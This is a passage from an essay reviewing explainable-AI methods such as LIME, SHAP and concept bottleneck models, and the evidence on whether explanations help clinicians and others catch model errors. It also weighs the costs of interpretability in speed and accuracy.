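The next step is to plant a known shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did with X-rays. In a text classifier, the shortcut can be a single word. If the model relies on that word but a method doesn't rank it near the top, the method is unsuitable for this purpose, whatever its theoretical basis.

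On an ordinary model, an evaluator can test an explanation by using it to predict how the output will change and then querying the model, as with the nurse's question about normal lactate. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* ran a related check by comparing how pairs of models responded to changed features with what their explanations implied. About 14% of the pairs it could test broke the expected relation, for both LIME and SHAP. This is a bigger problem for LIME, because SHAP values aren't guaranteed to predict such changes, as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows.

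*GRANITE* (2026) focuses on two sources of disagreement, feature interactions and feature correlations, and looks for regions of the data where methods agree. In the alarm model, patients with low blood pressure form such a region, and their score is $0.1 + 0.6L + 0.1F$. For these patients, LIME gives high lactate a weight of 0.6 at any kernel width, and SHAP gives the same if its baseline is a patient without the findings.

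### When the output is text

LIME and SHAP need a number to explain, and a large language model returns text. It may also return different text when someone repeats the same prompt. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. (LIME-LLM, from Mihaila and colleagues, explains only ordinary classifiers.)

gSMILE, a 2025 adaptation of LIME, removes parts of the prompt, has the model answer again, and measures how much the new answer differs from the original. Each altered prompt requires another call to the model, and a small change in the prompt can produce a very different answer.

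*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) instead queries the large model once and keeps its answer fixed. A smaller open model then calculates how probable that answer is when parts of the prompt are missing. A weighted sum fitted to the changes in probability gives the attributions. On 50 general-knowledge questions with hand-labelled important words, RoPE-LIME had an AUC of 0.56 and gSMILE had 0.43, which is worse than guessing. RoPE-LIME did better at finding the sentences that supported an answer, with an AUC of 0.89 when choosing from two or three sentences, but only 0.62 with nine to eleven.

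These scores measure agreement with human labels, and the probabilities come from a smaller model than the one that wrote the answer. The small model may rely on a sentence that the large one ignored, so Rudin's objection applies here too. Deleting the top-ranked sentence and querying the large model again would test this directly.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a surrogate on many of a large language model's prompts and answers to score how well prompt sentences and answer sentences fit together. A second network then picks the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen answer sentence, without further calls to the language model. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal, since a prompt sentence can match the answer's content without having influenced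 it. They also warn against just asking the language model for its reasons, because it can give a plausible account that doesn't match how it produced the answer.

For a safety decision, it may be better to define the number to be explained first. A hospital could sample 20 answers from a model for the same patient note and record the share that recommend admission. LIME and SHAP could then explain that share like any other score. But 1,000 perturbations with 20 answers each would take 20,000 model calls, and a share near one half would still have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

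## Do explanations help people make safer decisions?

An explanation can match the model and stay the same on every run without helping people make better decisions. A doctor or pilot needs to act on the model's correct outputs and overrule its wrong ones. To test whether explanations help with this, researchers give one group the model's output and another group the same output with an explanation, then compare how often each group accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Comparing the second group with people who had no AI would not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the output.

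Overall accuracy can hide what changed. If the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, the person and the model together have an accuracy of

$$A = p\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,a_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ is how often the person decides correctly when the model is right, and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is how often they do so when it is wrong. Suppose the model is right 84% of the time, and explanations raise $a_{\text{right}}$ by 2 percentage points but lower $a_{\text{wrong}}$ by 10. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.08 points, which hardly any experiment could detect, although people now miss far more of the model's mistakes. Researchers call accepting wrong outputs overreliance, and rejecting right ones underreliance. A clear gain in accuracy is ambiguous too. As *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out, people may have become better at telling good advice from bad, or they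 may just be taking more of it.

How much people say they trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. A 2025 review of 229 studies, *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, finds that researchers usually measure trust by asking people and reliance by watching what they do. A 2026 review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, highlights an experiment in which 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These scores came from questionnaires, so they don't show that counterfactuals led to better decisions.

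### The average effect is small

The largest recent synthesis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pools 33 studies of classification tasks. It measures effects as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People who had AI with explanations scored 0.52 higher than people with no AI, and 0.09 higher than people who saw only the AI's output (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, based on 7,706 participants). If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one who saw only the output about 52.5% of the time.

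Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poorly documented random assignment. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. Feature attributions such as LIME's had a small positive effect of 0.11, but the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance. The pooled score measures overall accuracy, so it can't separate overreliance from underreliance. Some of the AI-only groups also saw a confidence score, which makes it harder for the groups given explanations to outperform them.

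Results from medical studies are just as mixed. The 2026 scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured performance with explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In one study from the imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The additional gain with the map was not statistically significant.

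### What happens when the AI is wrong

According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), many early studies made explanations look better than they were. In each study the paper lists, the AI was more accurate than the people using it. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, for instance, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI and explanations 74.6%. Anything that makes people agree with a more accurate AI will raise their score, and they would have done best by always following its advice.

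Bansal and colleagues chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. LIME selected the words to highlight in the reviews, while a person wrote the explanations for the logic questions. One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation of that answer, or of the two most likely answers.

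On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights scored 88%. On the other two tasks, people with AI also beat both people alone and the AI alone, and explanations again brought no significant improvement. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

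When Bansal and colleagues replaced LIME's highlights with phrases a person had chosen, accuracy did not rise significantly. However, 70% of participants who saw these phrases on the beer task rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

These were online workers reading reviews, and a wrong answer cost them a few cents. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the closest equivalent with clinicians. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two cases without AI and six with it, including three with a model the researchers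 had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the AI's predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

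With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians performing worse than with no AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a news article on the trial, describes a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps contained a clue to this bias because they highlighted signs of low bone density, which reveal age but have no bearing on pneumonia. The students in the husky experiment noticed a similar clue, the snow, but they had been asked to work out how the classifier worked, whereas the clinicians were asked to diagnose a patient, as they would in practice.

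Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps rather than LIME, and they used written cases rather than patients on a ward. But I don't expect LIME's highlighted patches to do much better, because they also mark a region without showing what in it the model responded to.

### Readable models and trained readers

If people failed only because post-hoc explanations are unfaithful, showing them the model itself should help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which had either two or eight features, and others saw the same models as black boxes. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments, and the models gave the same prices on the cases used for comparison.

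People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other participants did, even though following it would have improved their estimates. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people with the black box. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

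The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of showing the formula essentially disappeared.

Training does not reliably protect people either. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine an income model using either SHAP or the graphs of an additive model. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed a problem. One participant saw the spike and reasoned, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of six issues, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of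 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This half were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave a favourable rating. Participants with the additive model read their charts more accurately than those with SHAP, which supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models. Every group had a tool, so the study is evidence that people misread explanations, but not that explanations do more harm than having none.

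Experience may help somewhat. Kaur and colleagues saw less of this bias towards deployment among experienced data scientists. For *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 experts and novices. They found that novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts used them efficiently and cautiously.

### Why explanations fail to expose mistakes

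People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Some of Kaur's participants trusted SHAP because it was popular, without understanding its values. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 200 people in which local feature explanations directly reduced harmful use of the AI's advice. But they also raised trust in the AI's competence and shifted responsibility towards it, which encouraged overreliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

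People also have limited attention to give an explanation. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight features and their coefficients made larger errors than the other groups that were given a model. An intensive-care doctor has much less time than someone estimating prices at home, and reads the explanation with alarms and other patients to attend to.

The most basic problem is that many explanations give the reader no independent way to check the output. For example, if an explanation includes the line "lactate > 2.4: +0.3", a nurse can confirm that the patient's lactate is above 2.4, but not that this should add 0.3 to the patient's risk, or that the model really gives it that weight. An explanation can also support a wrong answer with details that are true. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, the AI wrongly calls a book review positive and highlights its most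 positive sentence. The sentence is positive, but a reader who stops there misses the review's negative ending. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites evidence that a person's ability to independently verify a claim predicts reliance better than the presence of an explanation does.

### When explanations have helped

An explanation should be most useful when checking it takes less work than solving the problem from scratch. If a model flags a fracture and marks the place, a radiologist can check that spot faster than they could search the whole image. A list of 20 weights behind a predicted risk of death doesn't make the prediction easier to check in this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a study of this idea, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Marking the place makes a false alarm easy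 to dismiss, but it doesn't help a radiologist find a fracture the model missed.

The results for book reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues fit this account. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence, the reverse of the result for beer. People working alone correctly judged most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw these obvious errors and learned to rely on the AI less. Participants also received the correct answer after every review, feedback that doctors rarely get.

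*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a 2025 study of lay people reading radiology reports, found that even when both the person and the AI had started with a wrong answer, seeing the AI's explanation moved people's judgments towards the right one. The medical scoping review also includes two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, which is desirable for safety.

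Other favourable results need careful interpretation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. People tend to be poor at this task, as the hotel reviews showed, so part of the gain could come from following the AI more often. The 2024 study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so accepting the advice more often could only improve accuracy. The study therefore can't show whether clinicians would have caught a mistake.

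Sometimes it is right to encourage people to accept a model's advice more often. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found underreliance more common than overreliance. In the apartment experiments, too, people would have done better on ordinary cases if they had kept the model's price. Whether a hospital should encourage acceptance depends on how often its model is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does.

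How a system presents its output may matter as much as the explanation. In the third apartment experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who could see its formula were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the first two experiments. The note about unusual apartments also helped. Both measures direct attention to the case itself rather than explain the model's reasoning. A warning that an input is unusual would be easy to add to many safety-critical systems.

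### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians from the intensive-care unit and emergency department of a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive-care staff to imagine an unexpected alarm warning that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest. They asked the emergency staff to imagine a patient who looked well but had a high-risk score.

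The clinicians did want to know which features influenced a prediction, so that they could compare them with their own judgment and justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. LIME is meant to identify these features. The clinicians also wanted to know how certain the model was, which changes in the patient over time had influenced it, and what information it lacked. Some suggested that the system should stay silent unless it was very certain, because frequent alarms already wore them out. They thought examples of similar patients could be somewhat useful in diagnosis, but not when time was short.

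Continued use would depend on whether the tool kept being right about their own patients. The ten participants already knew machine-learning tools and were describing what they would want from an imaginary system. The evidence from Bansal and colleagues suggests that people can value explanations that don't improve their decisions.

### A sepsis alarm without explanations

Clinicians at Duke University's hospital came to use a black-box system, Sepsis Watch, without any explanation of its predictions. Every hour, it estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built and introduced it. An earlier warning system had fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its alerts. With Sepsis Watch, a specialist nurse reviews the alerts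 and phones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat the patient.

The team chose not to prioritise explanations. Experts disagree about what counts as sepsis, and the standard treatment is the same whatever the cause. Doctors also rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work, as long as they know how often the results are wrong.

So the team focused on showing how well the model performed. They trained it on the hospital's records, compared it with other methods, and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. Four clinicians who had helped design the system tried it during a three-month silent period before launch. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, designed like a drug label, listed an AUC of 0.88 on held-out records and 0.94 on a later six-month period. It warned against use in intensive care without further testing and stated that the model gives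 no reasons for a high score. A committee met monthly to review problems, an outside board oversaw safety, and the clinical team discussed switching the system off if care did not improve.

Rejecting wrong outputs was a large part of the job, because only 20% of the patients above the high-risk threshold were true cases. Sendak and colleagues report that staff may have believed the model too readily at first and then adjusted. The nurses also developed an unplanned habit of reading the patient's record before phoning a doctor, which gave them information that did not come from the model's score.

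The paper is good evidence that clinicians will adopt an unexplained model, but weaker evidence that their decisions became safer. The team was evaluating its own system, the clinical trial results were not yet available, and no group of nurses used a version with explanations. Doctors still wanted reasons before treating a patient, and the nurses found them in the patient's record.

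## Does explainability cost accuracy or speed?

Explainability can make a system slower, less accurate or both, depending on how developers achieve it. Post-hoc methods such as LIME leave the model's predictions unchanged, but LIME has to run the model hundreds or thousands of times for each explanation. Replacing a black-box model with an interpretable one avoids that delay but may make the predictions worse. Developers can also rebuild a complex model so that its output passes through steps a person can read, which can raise or lower its accuracy.

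### Explaining thirty frames a second

Suppose an automated car's camera delivers 30 frames a second and LIME uses its default of 1,000 perturbations per image. Explaining every frame then takes 30,000 model runs a second, on top of the 30 needed for driving. A processor that can run the model 200 times a second is more than fast enough for driving, but would need 150 seconds to explain one second of video.

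The perturbations are independent, so a computer with enough processors can run them side by side. This shortens the wait without reducing the amount of computing. In the experiments by Lindl and colleagues, LIME took about 4 seconds per photograph, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 56 metres. Using 100 perturbations instead of 1,000 would cut the load to 3,000 runs a second but roughly triple the random error in the weights. A gradient map takes only about as much computing as a few ordinary runs, but it requires access to the inside of the network.

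*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) lists slowness among the main obstacles to using these methods in industry. It reports that the open-source versions of LIME and SHAP scale poorly to large volumes of data, and that many organisations have failed to deliver explanations quickly enough for their users. SHAP is slow partly because computing exact values is NP-hard, even for logistic regression. In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast as features are added.

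Explaining a whole model through its individual predictions takes many times more computation than explaining one prediction. With the LIME package's defaults for tables, submodular pick explains 1,000 cases with 5,000 perturbations each, or 5 million model runs. At a thousandth of a second per run, that takes about 83 minutes. A developer can leave it running overnight, but the delay matters most to an operator who has to act on the output immediately. A system could explain only selected events, such as hard braking, but the explanation would still arrive after the event. The explanation should also run on separate hardware, because sharing a processor with the driving model can delay the model's predictions.

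Interpretable models are usually quick to run, and their explanations need no further queries. The pneumonia model looks up 56 values and adds them, and those values are the explanation. Training an interpretable model can be slow, though. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) timed 16 interpretable methods in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. One of them searches for the best possible small decision tree, while the ordinary method chooses one split at a time. The search produced much smaller trees with similar accuracy, but took about 100 times as long to train.

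*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) gives a theoretical example of the same trade-off. Take an alarm rule of the form "$A_1$ or $A_2$ or $A_3$", where each part is a list of yes/no findings that must all hold. Such a rule is easy to read, but no algorithm can reliably learn rules of this form in a time that grows only moderately with the number of findings, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Learning becomes fast if the algorithm may instead return a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "$u$ or $v$ or $w$", where each letter stands for a finding or its absence. Every three-part rule can be rewritten as such a list. With 20 findings, however, the algorithm starts from $(2 \times 20)^3 = 64{,}000$ candidate conditions, and the list it returns may be too long for anyone to follow.

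That result covers the worst case, and a slow search is practical for a hospital that retrains its model once a year. Long training times are a bigger problem for systems that developers must update every day.

### A chart drawn without data

Rudin rejects as a myth the common assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate. Her example is a chart from a call for proposals on explainable AI by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. The chart places types of model along a smooth curve, with accuracy falling as explainability rises, but it isn't based on data and its axes have no units. Rudin also asks which algorithms could have produced such a curve. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would hardly be a fair test of whether interpretable models are less accurate.

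She argues that on structured data with meaningful features, such as age, blood pressure or the number of previous arrests, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the features properly. A comparison on a fixed dataset also misses much of the benefit of readability, because in practice people look at the results, correct the data and train again.

Interpretability helped improve accuracy in Rudin's project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on any fixed version of the dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and fixing these improved performance significantly. The most accurate models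 they found were small and used meaningful features.

Her other main example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. A list of three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one ($1 - 0.99^{130}$). A complicated model can therefore be less accurate in use than in testing.

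The COMPAS comparison shows only that one secret model adds little. To support the broader claim that no black box could do better, Rudin cites studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well under many definitions of reoffending. But reoffending may be hard for any method to predict from the available records. If so, these results are weak evidence about problems where the outcome is more predictable.

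Others still expect a trade-off. Dziugaite and colleagues quote the 2015 pneumonia paper of Caruana and colleagues as stating that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". Much of this disagreement is about scope. Rudin denies that a trade-off is necessary, but she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. She also accepts that some application might require a complete black box, but writes that she has not come across one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, fields where the data are mostly tabular.

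### What the pneumonia model gave up

In the 1990s pneumonia project, researchers gave up some accuracy when they rejected the neural network because of the asthma rule. Logistic regression had an AUC 0.09 lower, which means it would rank about nine fewer pairs correctly out of every 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used an interpretable additive model without losing accuracy on the records they studied. Its AUC was about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest and 0.84 for logistic regression.

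Correcting the asthma rule would probably lower the additive model's measured accuracy, though. The asthmatic patients in the test set also received intensive care, so a model that treats asthma as protective predicts their outcomes better than one that doesn't. On held-out records, the correction would look like a loss of accuracy caused by interpretability, even though the corrected model is safer to use. The cleaned newsgroup classifier likewise did worse on held-out posts but better on new web pages.

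### Evidence from tables

The study by Billa and colleagues, the broadest recent test of interpretable methods, covers 137 datasets where the model predicts a number and 79 where it chooses between two classes. The best method overall was the explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the same general form as the pneumonia model.

The choice of method mattered a great deal for predicting numbers. Explainable boosting machines did best, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Plain linear models were near the bottom. For choosing between classes, most methods' results overlapped too much to rank. Explainable boosting had a slight advantage, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, did poorly.

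The main comparison contains no black-box models, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. It does show how someone could overestimate that loss. If a team finds a large gap between a neural network and linear regression, the gap may reflect the weakness of linear regression rather than of interpretable models in general. Billa and colleagues cite a narrower 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

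Trade-offs also appear within the interpretable methods. Adding squares and products of features to a linear model made it more accurate but gave its formulas many more terms. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but less well on larger ones. More search time did not help, and its formulas stayed short, so the researchers suspect that its strong bias toward short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns.

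For safety, accuracy on data that differs from the training data matters more than accuracy on similar data. Billa and colleagues measured this by making the outcomes in the test set differ from those in training, for example by changing the share of positive cases. The three leading methods kept their lead when the task was to predict numbers. Decision trees and the linear models with added products lost ground, while a linear model that drops weak features held up better. Neither simplicity nor a good score on the ordinary test guarantees robustness.

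Two older studies test the trade-off more directly. *Trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for predictive in silico modeling* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2011) compared opaque and transparent methods on 16 drug-discovery tasks. The opaque methods were generally more accurate, but often only slightly. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) examined two public-policy problems and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It also tested whether people understood the models, for example by asking them to anticipate a model's output. People did not reliably understand the supposedly interpretable models better than the black boxes, so a team that gives up accuracy for a simpler model may gain little understanding.

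Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, try to avoid the choice between accuracy and explainability by making a neural network readable. They train an ordinary network, then use a sparse autoencoder to re-express its last internal layer as a larger set of features, only some of which are active for any one case. For each feature, they look for a short rule that describes the training cases where it is most active, such as "not married, aged 37 or under, and fewer than 12 years of education". The final prediction is a weighted sum of the features.

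The table compares XNNTab with XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, and with the better of two simple models, logistic regression and a single decision tree. It reports F1 scores averaged over the classes.

| Dataset | XGBoost | Better simple model | XNNTab | Average active features per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 29 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 33 |
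| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.700 | 19 |
| Spam email | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.948 | 3 |
| Forest cover | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 115 |
| Hand gestures | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 32 |
| Car evaluation | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 27 |

On five of the seven datasets, the better simple model was within 0.05 of XGBoost, much as Rudin would expect. The gap was larger on forest cover and hand gestures. XNNTab closed nearly all of it on hand gestures but only about a third on forest cover. The comparison leaves out explainable boosting machines, the strongest method in the study by Billa and colleagues, so it doesn't show whether XNNTab beats the best interpretable alternative.

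It may also be hard to read. A forest-cover prediction uses 115 active features on average, too many for a person to take in. The rules describe the features only partly. The marriage, age and education rule covers 61% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and some features have no rule. The weighted sum uses the features, not the rules, so a reader who follows the rules is again reading an approximation. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that describing the features with rules is post-hoc and sometimes incomplete.

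### Why every outcome is possible

Dziugaite and colleagues explain these mixed results without having to define interpretability. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models a developer is willing to consider, and let $\mathcal{H}_I$ be those among them that the intended users would accept as interpretable. Requiring interpretability means choosing from the smaller set. The error rate $R$ of the chosen model $\hat h$ on new cases has two parts:

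$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the set. Restricting the set to interpretable models can't lower this error, because those models were already available. The estimation error arises because a developer has limited data and may pick a model that fits chance patterns in it. This error is often smaller for a smaller set, which offers fewer ways to fit those patterns. Requiring an interpretable model therefore reduces accuracy only if the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls.

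Suppose, as an invented example, that with unlimited training data the best black box would have an error rate of 3% and the best interpretable model 5%. Training on only 500 records adds 5 percentage points to the black box's error and 1 point to the interpretable model's, and these additions are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. The interpretable model is then more accurate at 500 records (6% error against 8%), the two are equal at 2,000 (5.5%), and the black box is more accurate above 2,000.

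| Training records | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 + 5 = 8% | 5 + 1 = 6% |
| 2,000 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5% | 5 + 0.5 = 5.5% |
| 50,000 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5% | 5 + 0.1 = 5.1% |

The square root comes from a standard bound in learning theory. With $m$ training records, the estimation error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

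where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the set can label in every possible way. A richer set has a $d$ at least as large. The decline of symbolic regression on larger datasets fits this account, since a strict limit on complexity helps less as the data grows.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many records it needs. Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that if the black box can achieve almost zero error, its estimation error may shrink much faster, in proportion to $1/m$. The interpretable model may then have no advantage even with moderate amounts of data. The analysis also assumes that people judge each model as either interpretable or not, and that this judgment does not depend on the training data.

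Explaining a model after training doesn't affect its accuracy, but training it so that its explanations come out well can. A developer could also accept only networks that a LIME-style surrogate imitates closely, but that would leave a smaller set to choose from, which might exclude the most accurate one.

Why would a smaller set so often contain a model that is nearly as good? One reason is that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Researchers call these the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event:

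$$\{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat R(h) \le \hat R(h^*) + \varepsilon \,\},$$

where $\hat R$ is the error on the training data, $h^*$ is the model with the lowest such error, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss the developer will tolerate. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models. Dziugaite and colleagues describe work by Semenova and Rudin that uses this idea to detect when a simple and accurate model is likely to exist. Somebody still has to find the model, which brings back the cost in training time. And two models with the same average error can fail on different patients, so membership of the set doesn't make them equally safe.

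### Images, sensors and language

The argument for simple models holds only when their input features are meaningful. A doctor can interpret a rule about lactate but not one about the brightness of pixel 4,017, which has no medical meaning, and the same tumour may appear at different pixels in the next scan. A linear model of raw pixels, although simple, is therefore neither accurate nor informative. For images, a readable model needs meaningful intermediate features, and deep networks are the best tool for extracting them.

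Sensor data lies between tables and images. The gesture dataset in the XNNTab study comes from recordings of moving hands, which its creators converted into 32 numbers per moment. Logistic regression scored only 0.22 on it and a decision tree 0.45, compared with 0.64 for XGBoost, by far the largest gap of the study's seven datasets. One dataset isn't conclusive, but it shows that putting measurements in a table doesn't guarantee that simple models will match complex ones if no single column means much by itself.

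For language tasks, how much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on the task. On the spam dataset, which reduces each email to 57 numbers, mostly the frequencies of particular words and characters, logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost. An interpretable model may be good enough for a narrow yes/no question like this. No interpretable model comes near a large language model at answering open questions or summarising a patient's history, so the realistic options there are to use a black box or not automate the task.

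Concept bottleneck models bring some readability to images. One network first predicts concepts that people have named, and a second, usually simpler, model makes the final prediction from those concepts alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

For a knee X-ray $x$, the concepts $\hat c$ might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and $\hat y$ is the predicted severity of arthritis. A radiologist who notices that the model wrongly reported a bone spur can correct that entry and see how the predicted severity changes.

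In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues compared standard networks with bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as wing color and then use them to predict the answer. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the standard network misidentified about 17.5% of the birds. A bottleneck model that learned both steps together misidentified about 20%, and models that learned them separately misidentified about 24%.

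The list of concepts explains much of this. If it leaves out a detail that separates two species, the second step can't recover it. Training both steps together can avoid this, because the network may encode extra information in the exact concept scores. This effect, called leakage, raises accuracy, but a score of 0.7 for "bone spur" may then carry information unrelated to bone spurs. The first step also remains a black box, so a user can see that the model reported a bone spur but not why. And someone has to label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive when it takes a radiologist.

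Newer techniques add concepts to an existing model. In March 2026, MIT News described one that converts any computer vision model into one that explains its predictions through concepts. CW-Net, a driving system from the automated-vehicle company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a similar idea. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), by an engineer at Motional, describes how the team replaced the last layer of a trained driving network with one that recognises situations such as "close to cyclist". A new final layer uses those situations to choose how to drive, and a display shows them.

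CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading driving algorithms on a benchmark. Tomov warns that adding explanations carelessly can make a system slower and worse at driving. The network therefore had to be partly retrained, but its explanation is available as soon as the car makes its decision, without the repeated queries LIME needs.

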